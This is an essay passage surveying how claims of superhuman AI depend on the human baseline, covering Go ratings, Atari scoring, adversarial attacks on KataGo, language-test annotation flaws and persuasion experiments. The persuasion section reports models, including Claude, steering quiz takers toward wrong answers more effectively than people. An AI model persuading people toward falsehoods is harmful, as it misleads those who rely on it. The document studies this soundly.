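Readers of the forum post suggested using longer passages. One proposed that players read a new story and, for each sentence or paragraph, pick the real continuation from among several false ones written by a language model. This reader expected people to do better at this than at predicting single tokens. That may well have been true in 2022, when models often became incoherent over long passages, but the difficulty depends on which model writes the false continuations, and later models write much better ones.

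None of these formats would give people the models' knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the result may be confounded by models' ability to store more general knowledge than people can. That matters when comparing skill at reasoning or planning. But if the claim is only that models predict web text better, knowing more names and facts is a legitimate part of that ability.

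A fairer format could plausibly let people match a model the size of GPT-2 small. After peer review, Roger, a co-author of the paper, wrote that the original results were slightly overstated and backed away from a firm verdict on that model. He remained confident that people would lose badly to the smallest models in practical use, such as StableLM-1.6B. That seems right, since GPT-3, now a very old model, was nearly twice as accurate as the players in a game that didn't ask for probabilities.

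Barnett objected to the task itself. If engineers trained a robot to play tennis by having it imitate human players, he argued, most people would call it human-level when it played as well as a person, not when it could predict an expert's next muscle movement. By analogy, a language model would reach human level when judges could no longer tell its long texts from human ones. Another commenter replied that this standard rules out a superhuman score, because if the goal is to produce exactly what people would write, people are perfect at it by definition.

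## Games: a two-hour tester, world records and champions

Games with a winner avoid this problem, because a program can win without playing exactly as a person would. Chess and Go also have recognised champions, which makes the human standard unusually clear. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, in 2016.

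### What a rating gap predicts

Serious players of both games have an *Elo rating*, a number that goes up when they do better than their opponents' ratings predicted and down when they do worse. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Only the gap matters, so a rating means nothing without other players to compare it with.

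*The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* puts Lee Sedol's rating at about 3,500 and that of Ke Jie, the top player in 2017, at 3,670. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185.

| Rating gap | Example | Expected score of the stronger player |
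|---|---|---|
| 170 | Ke Jie against Lee Sedol | 73% |
| 400 | | 91% |
| 800 | | 99% |
| 1,285 | AlphaGo Zero against a human rated 3,900 | 99.94% |

The best human in history might win one game in about 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Nobody has played 1,600 games to check, and people would lose practically every time, so AlphaGo Zero's rating has to come from games against other programs. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* gives part of the chain of results linking it to human players. A version called AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later. The 89–11 result alone corresponds to a gap of about 360 rating points. The 3–0 result would be weak evidence by itself, since a player as good as Ke Jie would win 3–0 one time in eight, but Master also won all its games against other leading professionals.

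Linking results like this assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more easily. This assumption works well for people playing ordinary Go.

Ratings also don't measure how far a player is from perfect play. After his defeat, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The 89–11 result suggests that the program that beat him was also far from perfect.

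### Two hours at an Atari

The human standard is less clear for old video games. Researchers often test learning programs on a collection of about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Most of these games have a score but no opponent, so there are no ratings, and a score of 7,000 means little without a human score to compare it with.

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported that their program DQN, which saw only the screen and the score, had reached a level comparable to that of a professional games tester across 49 games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours. That makes this a trained baseline, but only just. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for what researchers now call the human-normalised score:

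100 × (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score).

An agent here is a program that plays the game. Pressing buttons at random earns 0%, and matching the tester earns 100%.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the tester's scores a beginner's baseline. They replaced them with the world records listed on the website Twin Galaxies, which covered 58 of their 61 games, and otherwise kept the same formula. In Space Invaders, random play gets about 136 points and the tester got 1,669. The world record is 621,535. Their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, averaged 7,385, which on the tester's scale is

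100 × (7,385 − 136) / (1,669 − 136) = 473%,

and on the world-record scale is

100 × (7,385 − 136) / (621,535 − 136) = 1.2%.

| Player | Space Invaders points | Tester's scale | World-record scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 136 | 0% | 0% |
| Professional tester | 1,669 | 100% | 0.25% |
| Rainbow-IQN | 7,385 | 473% | 1.2% |
| World-record holder | 621,535 | about 40,500% | 100% |

The agent is either nearly five times as good as a human or about a hundredth as good, and both figures are correct.

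This difference varies a lot between games. The median world record is 4,400% on the tester's scale. In Pong, where the maximum is 21 points, the tester averaged 14.6, so a champion had little room to do better. In Video Pinball, the tester scored 17,668 points, hardly more than the 15,721 from random play, and the record is over 89 million. When the tester barely beats random play, the scale divides by a very small number, so an agent that is only moderately good at the game can score thousands of per cent.

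Toromanoff and colleagues then re-scored Rainbow, one of the best agents of the time. Its published median on the tester's scale was about 200%. Against the world records, its median was 2.83%, and it beat the record in three of the 58 games. Rainbow-IQN had a median of 3.13% and beat four records. In half of the games, each agent had covered about 3% or less of the distance from random play to the world record.

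One odd failure was in Bowling, where the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. Its designers had followed common practice and clipped every reward to at most one point, so a big score for ten strikes in a row earned the agent no more reward than a single pin.

The few records the agents beat depended on long playing times. Neither agent beat any record when games were limited to five minutes, and each beat one with a 30-minute limit. Without a limit, Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender. People set their records over several hours of play and eventually have to sleep. Those three wins therefore count if the claim is about final scores, but they are weak evidence of superhuman skill at each moment.

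World records are also a harsh standard in that a record is the best game anyone has submitted, while the agents' figures are averages over 100 consecutive games. It would be more natural to compare those averages with a record holder's ordinary game, which might be well below the record. But this seems unlikely to explain the 84-fold gap in Space Invaders.

Researchers claimed superhuman performance for an agent that beat the human baseline in all 57 games of a standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that the agents of the time were still far from superhuman, because world records represent human ability better than the usual baseline does. It adds that people haven't completely mastered most of the games, so even the records are only lower bounds on what humans could achieve.

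Even when world records are the standard, the scores from different games still have to be combined. *GDI* (2021) suggests that an agent has really reached the superhuman level when its average across games passes 100% of the world records. But a score of 5,700% in one game would bring the average of 57 games to 100%, even if the agent scored 0% in the rest. The paper therefore also reports an average that caps each game at 200%. An agent could still pass by doubling the record in just over half of the games and playing the others at random. Counting the games in which the agent beats the record, as Toromanoff and colleagues also do, makes such a result easier to recognise.

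### A bad player who beats the best program

KataGo is a Go program that anyone can download. It is stronger than an older program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to beat KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary began with random moves against an early, weaker version and moved on to stronger versions once it was winning. When planning its moves, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

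The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This was arguably a technicality, and it only worked when KataGo did little or no looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to let it surround a large ring of KataGo's stones, then captured the whole ring.

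The adversary won most games even when KataGo examined far more positions per move than it needs to beat any human. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 positions per move. At that setting, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the version with the passing trick blocked. It won 72% of games against the ordinary version at ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

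The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. Since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, the results form a circle that ratings can't describe. The adversary's 72% win rate against KataGo implies that it should be rated about 160 points above KataGo, but its losses imply that it should be rated below an amateur.

According to Wang and colleagues, human experts can learn the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. If "superhuman" means that no person can win, KataGo wasn't superhuman, although its results against professionals didn't show this. A lifetime of practice at Go hadn't prepared people to beat KataGo, because they needed practice at beating that particular program. KataGo came close to being a real example of Burden's hypothetical chess computer, which could defeat a world champion and lose to an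 amateur.

Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Their adversary wins without playing Go well, as does a person who copies it. The contest was also uneven, because the adversary could train against KataGo for as long as it needed while KataGo learned nothing from its defeats. A professional who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably be more careful next time.

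But professionals also prepare for particular opponents, and a player who can't adjust to a known trick has a real weakness. KataGo still seems to be better than any human at ordinary Go, but humans could beat it. People who hear "superhuman" may well assume it means both better than any human at ordinary play and unbeatable by humans.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers trained new attackers against the newer versions:

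| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, passing trick blocked | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attacker that beat the May 2024 version used a bigger, more oblong ring. A different attack led KataGo to give away two stones. The repairs seem to have made successful attacks harder to find, since the win rates are lower than those against the 2022 version using the same amount of search or much more. But KataGo still has the weakness, because it loses more than half its games to a specialised opponent.

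### Professionals who learned from the programs

The human side of the comparison has moved as well. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using up to the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality of the professional's move is

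100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move).

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the quality is 97%.

The quality of players' Go moves hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available. Shin and colleagues also looked at the move at which each game first differed from every earlier recorded game. Before 2016, these new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other comparable moves. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

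Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains simply add up, an improvement of 0.6 points per move raises a player's chance of winning by about 18 points against an opponent who hasn't improved.

Memorising the programs' moves probably doesn't explain all of the professionals' improvement. About 40% of the moves in the data match KataGo's choice, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a similar program. But when Shin and colleagues left out every matching move, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better right after an opponent made a move that KataGo wouldn't have chosen, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

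These checks don't remove the problem that KataGo scores the moves. A professional who picks up its general style will score higher for it, even on moves that differ from KataGo's choices. Since KataGo beats professionals so easily, its evaluations are probably right most of the time, though I wouldn't trust them for large rings of stones.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement either, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which the gain levelled off at two percentage points in less than two years and was much larger among younger players.

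Professional Go players got noticeably better within a few years of having stronger programs to learn from. Before 2016, they had seemed about as close to the limit of human ability as any group could be, with centuries of theory behind them and a standard of play that, as measured by KataGo, had not changed for 66 years. If a trained baseline can be that far below attainable human performance in Go, it is hard to be confident in a baseline based on a few hours of practice at another task. Even after improving, human players are still rated far below the programs.

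A chess experiment tried to teach a program's ideas more directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They call these patterns "concepts", though the patterns may have no name in any human language. They kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

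The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives a rating of 2600 to 2700 for one of them and 2700 to 2800 for the other three. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same positions, with no label or explanation, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts.

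| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first positions, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the squares around the enemy king. In some continuations, White could then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and his or her score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

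The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If the standard error comes from the spread across the 13 concepts, whole-number changes with this pattern must give at least 0.3. Even with that larger standard error, the gain would be unlikely to be pure luck.

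No control group took the second set of positions without first seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so it is also unclear how much the grandmasters learned about the particular concepts. They may have just realised that the answers would be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who always look for unusual ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept.

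The scoring may also have hidden some of what the grandmasters learned. In the second test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as a mistake. Even after the lesson, they got more than half of the positions wrong. AlphaZero's own moves were the answer key, so it would have got every position right.

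## Language tests whose answer key was written by people

People supply the answer key in most language tests, as AlphaZero's moves did in the chess lessons, and a system earns a point by giving the same answer. Between 2018 and 2021, systems overtook the human scores on two of the best-known tests of this kind, SQuAD and SuperGLUE.

For the reading test SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of words from the passage. *Exact match* is the share of answers identical to a gold label, while *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the gold label is "19 October 1512" and a system answers "October 1512", every word it gives is in the label, but it gives only two of the label's three words. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × ⅔ / (1 + ⅔), or 80%. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar,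 Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 questions that the passages don't answer. A system has to recognise these and abstain.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) combined eight tasks, such as answering yes/no questions about a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers built it because systems had already passed the human score on an earlier collection, GLUE, by 88.4 to 87.1. On the new tasks, people averaged 89.8 and the researchers' best system averaged 71.5. Part of this 18-point lead came from the choice of tasks, because the researchers left out several candidates on which BERT, a Google language model from 2018, beat their human baseline or came close. On one that involved spotting paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people scored 84%.

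The remaining gaps closed quickly, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to be hard to close. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), systems passed the human F1 on the original SQuAD in September 2018 and on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa then led SuperGLUE with a score of 90.3. By 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. The best systems were already close to full marks on several tasks, which left little room to measure stronger models, and both tests are now mainly of historical interest.

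### Who set the human scores

Four of the scores in SuperGLUE's human baseline came from earlier papers. Wang and colleagues measured the other six, including two for diagnostic sets that don't count towards the average.

| Test | People and preparation | Pay per hour | Items | How answers were combined | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowdworkers, about 24 seconds a question | $9 | Whole test | One person's answer, scored against the others' | 91.2 (F1) |
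| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers, about a minute a question | $10.50 | Whole test | Vote of 4.8 people on average | 89.5 (F1) |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | Crowdworkers, 20 practice items | $17 | 500 | Vote of five | 93.6 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | Annotators without dictionary definitions | Not given | 300 | Average of individual scores | 80.0 |
| MultiRC (reading across several sentences) | Four native speakers | Not given | Whole test | Majority vote | 81.8 (F1) |
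| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news text) | 2,257 crowdworkers with guidelines | $3.60 | Whole test | Not given | 91.7 (F1) |
| The other six | Crowdworkers, up to 30 practice items | $23.75 | 100 each, or all 146 for pronouns | Vote of five | 77 to 100 |

The practice items came with answers, so the baselines in the last row are for trained workers. Workers also had to score at least the median on the practice items before they could take the real test.

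Systems trained on far more examples than the people they were compared with saw. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the human baseline for GLUE, which includes a task about whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. On this task, BERT trained on 364,000 examples and got an F1 of 72.1, while people saw 20 examples and got 59.5. When Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's training to 1,000 examples, its score fell to 55.8. They had also struggled to write short instructions that matched the gold labels, so BERT probably did better partly because it had learned how the labellers decided which questions meant the same thing.

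Published estimates of the human score on SQuAD differ. The 2016 paper gives an F1 of 86.8% on the first release of the test, and the 2018 paper gives 91.2% on version 1.1. *NewsQA* (2016) quotes 90.5%, but reports 80.7% using a different way of measuring it. A system that scored 88% would have been above two of these four figures.

### Four objections

Some gold labels are wrong. One of SuperGLUE's yes/no questions asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the gold label is "yes", so a careful reader who answers "no" loses a point. In a MultiRC item about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect, so nobody who answers consistently can get both right.

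Declerck and colleagues argue that such errors hurt people more than systems, because systems can learn the patterns in the labels. Their evidence from one task, CommitmentBank, is less convincing. In one example, a speaker says, "I don't think they should abolish it", and the gold label for "they should abolish it" is "false". Declerck and colleagues object that doubting something doesn't make it false. But Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge how certain the *speaker* was, and by that standard the label looks right. Those crowdworkers scored over 95%.

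Hand-picked examples also don't show how common errors are. Other checks suggest that they are common enough to matter:

- In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators judged 13% of a set of SuperGLUE's yes/no questions unanswerable from the passage, though every one had a gold label. If a reader got the rest right and guessed on those, the score would be about 93.5%. The best system in 2023 had 92.4%.
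- In SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 supposedly unanswerable questions and found that 7% had answers. About half the test consists of such questions, so this alone would put roughly 3% of its labels in doubt. The best system led people by 4.1 points in exact match.

People and systems also answered different sets of items on seven of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. On the yes/no questions, people answered 100 and got 89 right, while systems answered all 3,245. With only 100 answers, the 95% interval for the human score runs from about 81% to 94%, so the best system, at 92.4%, may well be tied with people. Wang and colleagues chose the 100 questions at random, so the small sample makes the human score imprecise but doesn't bias it.

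Published accounts often leave out who the annotators were, how many took part or what instructions they had. These details matter because different people get different scores. On GLUE's task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the majority vote of five crowdworkers scored 66.4, on a scale where random answers get about zero and perfect ones 100. The majority vote of five linguistics doctoral students, in an earlier study with a smaller sample, scored 71.3. A system that scored 69 would have beaten the crowdworkers but not the students, and readers couldn't learn this from a report that mentioned only "human performance".

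The last objection is that low pay may have lowered the human scores, because poorly paid workers have good reason to hurry. Crowdworkers on ReCoRD earned about $3.60 an hour, half the US federal minimum wage, and scored 91.7, compared with 96.4 for the best system. Workers on SQuAD 1.1 earned $9 an hour at the recommended speed, or six cents a question. Nobody reran these tests at higher pay, so the size of the effect is unknown. The best-paid group scored 100% on two tasks but only 89% on the yes/no questions, so better pay doesn't bring every score close to perfect.

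Nangia and Bowman tried to reduce the effect of unclear items by looking only at those on which all five annotators agreed. The average human lead over BERT on GLUE grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This supports the idea that ambiguity had lowered human scores, but the selection also favours humans, since an answer that five people share is likely to match a key that other people wrote.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that the systems of 2023 were superhuman, and that without a properly run comparison, nobody could claim that people were still better either. Both conclusions seem right, because most of the flaws they found probably lowered the human scores, but no one had measured by how much.

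### When a better answer loses a point

If people write the answer key, a system that is more accurate than they are loses points whenever it correctly disagrees with the key. Better pay and more practice would not remove this more basic problem.

Suppose the key to a yes/no test is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. A system that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A person who answers only 90 questions correctly can score higher if most of their mistakes match the key's. If eight of their 10 mistakes are on questions where the key is also wrong, they agree with the key on those eight and on the 88 questions where both are right, so they score 96%.

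The SQuAD 1.1 human score is the clearest example of this problem. It compares one crowdworker's answers with those of other crowdworkers, so it measures how alike their answers are. A system can beat it by giving the typical answer more reliably than any one person does, which takes skill but doesn't require reading better than people.

### Estimating accuracy without the true answers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) offers a partial solution. It assumes that each item has one true answer, which nobody has seen. Researchers can still observe how often annotators agree with each other and how often the model agrees with their combined answer. With some further assumptions, these figures give an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is higher than the annotators' upper limit, the model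 is more accurate than the average annotator.

To find the annotators' limit, start with two of them, i and j. They agree whenever both are right, and sometimes also when both make the same mistake. Assume that i is at least as likely to be right when j is right as in general, which is plausible because some items are easier than others. Then

P(i and j agree) ≥ P(i is right) × P(j is right).

With K annotators there are K² ordered pairs, if we include each person paired with themselves, who always "agree". Averaging the right-hand side over all the pairs gives the square of the annotators' average accuracy. Therefore

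average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs).

Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a test in which five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their figures imply that two different annotators agreed about 77.2% of the time. Of the 25 pairs, five are people paired with themselves and 20 are real pairs, so the average agreement is

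(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.772) / 25 = 0.818.

The square root is 0.904, so the average annotator was right at most 90.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter limit of 87.9% (√0.772), which leaves out the five self-pairs. They didn't prove that this limit always holds, but it can be too low only if the annotators differ in accuracy, and the error is small unless they differ a lot.

The model's lower limit is its ordinary score, the share of items on which it agrees with the annotators' combined answer. Xu and colleagues assume that when the combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the mistake. If so, the score understates the model's accuracy. Suppose the combined answer is wrong on 80 of 1,000 yes/no questions. The model answers 890 of the other 920 correctly. Of the 80, it answers 50 correctly and repeats the mistake on 30. Its score is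 92% (890 + 30 matches), but its real accuracy is 94% (890 + 50 correct answers).

| Task | Proven limit for the average annotator | Tighter limit | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment on a five-step scale (SST-5) | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |

The best models beat both limits on SNLI and SST-2. On SST-5 the method doesn't certify any model. This doesn't show that people were better, because a model's true accuracy could be well above its lower limit and the annotators' true accuracy well below their upper limit.

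Because the agreement rates come from a finite number of items, N, the method also needs a margin for chance. It allows an error of t₁ in the agreement between annotators and t₂ in the model's score, chosen so that together they use up the gap between the two limits. The confidence that the model is better is then at least

1 − exp(−2N t₁²) − exp(−2N t₂²).

Xu and colleagues report 99.99% for the best SNLI model, using the tighter limit. With the proven limit of 90.4%, the margins can be only about 0.011 and 0.009, and for 10,000 items the formula gives 1 − 0.09 − 0.20, or about 71%. The tighter limit is probably close enough here, but the 99.99% figure depends on it. The best SST-2 model gets only 62% even with the tighter limit, because that test has just 1,821 items.

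The assumption about the model is the weakest part of the argument. The SNLI and sentiment models learned from labels people wrote, so they may have learned the mistakes that people share. On the same 1,000 questions, a model that got 870 of the 920 correctly labeled questions right and repeated 70 of the 80 mistakes in the key would score 94% but be right only 88% of the time. If the annotators' limit were 90.4%, the method would classify this model as superhuman even though the average annotator might be more accurate.

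The method also can't certify that a model beats the annotators' majority vote when that vote is the answer key, because the vote then matches the key on every question. "Superhuman" in this theory means better than the average annotator who labelled the data. SuperGLUE mostly used majority votes for its human scores, which is a higher standard than the average annotator.

### Tasks with an answer people didn't write

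To check their assumptions, Xu and colleagues needed tasks whose true answers they knew. They had a computer draw images of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and record the most common colour and the most common shape in each. Ten crowdworkers then judged 100 images for each task. On average they were right 83.6% of the time about colours and 54.2% about shapes. When one annotator was right, another was right 85.0% of the time about colours and 58.6% about shapes. Both figures are higher than the averages, so the assumption about annotators held. The assumption about models also held. On the images where the crowd's combined answer about shapes was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%.

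But those models learned from computer-generated images, apparently using the computer's own record of what each image contained, so they had no human mistakes to copy. The experiment therefore doesn't test the assumption where it is most likely to fail. Xu and colleagues sensibly recommend getting a few true answers wherever possible, to check the assumptions on the task itself.

When a task has a source of truth outside the annotators, researchers can measure both people and systems against it. The bloggers in the 2025 experiment reported their own gender, and GeoGuessr has the location of each picture. A system can then get credit for a right answer that every human judge missed. Some questions in the language tests could have such a source too. One yes/no question that annotators called unanswerable asks whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, which anyone with an American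 game and an Australian console could test.

Other questions have no obvious source of truth. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen, Declerck and colleagues gave 25 participants six items from WiC, SuperGLUE's test of word senses. One item compares "a depressing picture of life in Poland" with "no clear picture of himself or his world". Eighteen of the 25 thought "picture" had the same sense in both, but the gold label is that the senses differ. Most participants disagreed with the gold label on three of the six items.

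Six items are too few to judge the whole test. But its labels come from dictionaries and similar resources, and lexicographers warn that there is no definitive way to tell where one sense of a word ends and another begins. A system that matched the labels much better than those 25 people did would be better at predicting how a dictionary divides its entries, which is a narrower achievement than understanding words better than people do.

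## Persuasion: from ordinary people to debate champions

Researchers can score persuasion without an answer key by measuring how far someone's opinion or behaviour moves. Everyone has some practice at persuading, and salespeople, campaigners and competitive debaters have a lot. But hardly anyone trains for the task researchers give language models, which is to change a stranger's mind in 10 or 15 minutes by typing. Researchers therefore had to choose which people to compare with the models, and within three years they went from online workers paid a fixed fee to world championship debaters.

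### Online workers, with and without a reason to try

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents were given basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. They earned about $3.15 for completing it and could take part only once, to keep skill levels even, so the human baseline was untrained by design.

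When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. That means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% (1.81/2.81) of the cases where the two differed. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

The human opponents were also easy to beat. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue, so the average human persuader left their opponent agreeing with them less than before.

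Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. In an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error, after which the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts was no longer statistically significant.

People may be more persuasive when they have something to gain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders when they succeeded. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9% of the time when the persuader was human.

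Claude was especially good at misleading people. Quiz takers on their own got 70% of questions right. Human persuaders arguing for wrong answers lowered this by 7.8 percentage points, and Claude lowered it by 15.1. Some of Claude's advantage presumably came from knowledge, since the rules banned participants from searching the web, and a person who knows nothing about a trivia question's subject has few arguments to offer.

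Claude's advantage over people also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, leaving about four by the tenth. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one trusted it much less afterwards, but failed deception by human persuaders had no such effect. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly better than people overall, though Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment. So even against motivated amateurs, an AI's advantage depended on the model and on how far the quiz had progressed.

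### Champions and canvassers

Salvi and colleagues had suggested testing people from competitive debating and political campaigns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers 18,978 conversations in four experiments. Their 295 human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could win bonuses of £1,000.

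The first three experiments were about British policy, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The people to be persuaded were online workers paid about £12 an hour, who didn't know whether their partner was human. They rated their attitude on three 100-point scales before and after a typed conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

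The AI models were more persuasive than every group of people tested. The 19 canvassers, who earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare, moved attitudes 6.9 points further than the control conversation did (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5). The AI models moved attitudes 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

The debaters also had an unusual amount of help. They could choose and research their issues in advance, and they had hours of live practice. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI still won. These debaters are a real trained baseline, although a few hours or days of coaching is short compared with the years debaters spend debating.

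The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or the control AI, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The table gives the AI's lead over people in all three studies. The rows use different scales, so the leads can't be compared between rows.

| Study and AI | Human persuaders | Outcome | AI's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
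| Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal facts | Online workers on a fixed fee | Odds of closer agreement | 81% | 26% to 161% |
| Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 without them | Online workers on a fixed fee | Odds of closer agreement | 22% | −16% to 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Online workers paid for success | Quiz answers the persuader argued for | 7.6 points | 4.7 to 10.6 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, several models | 19 canvassers | Attitude from 0 to 100 | 5.9 points | 4.3 to 7.5 |
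| Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 canvassers | Pence given out of £1 | 10.8 pence | 6.4 to 15.1 |

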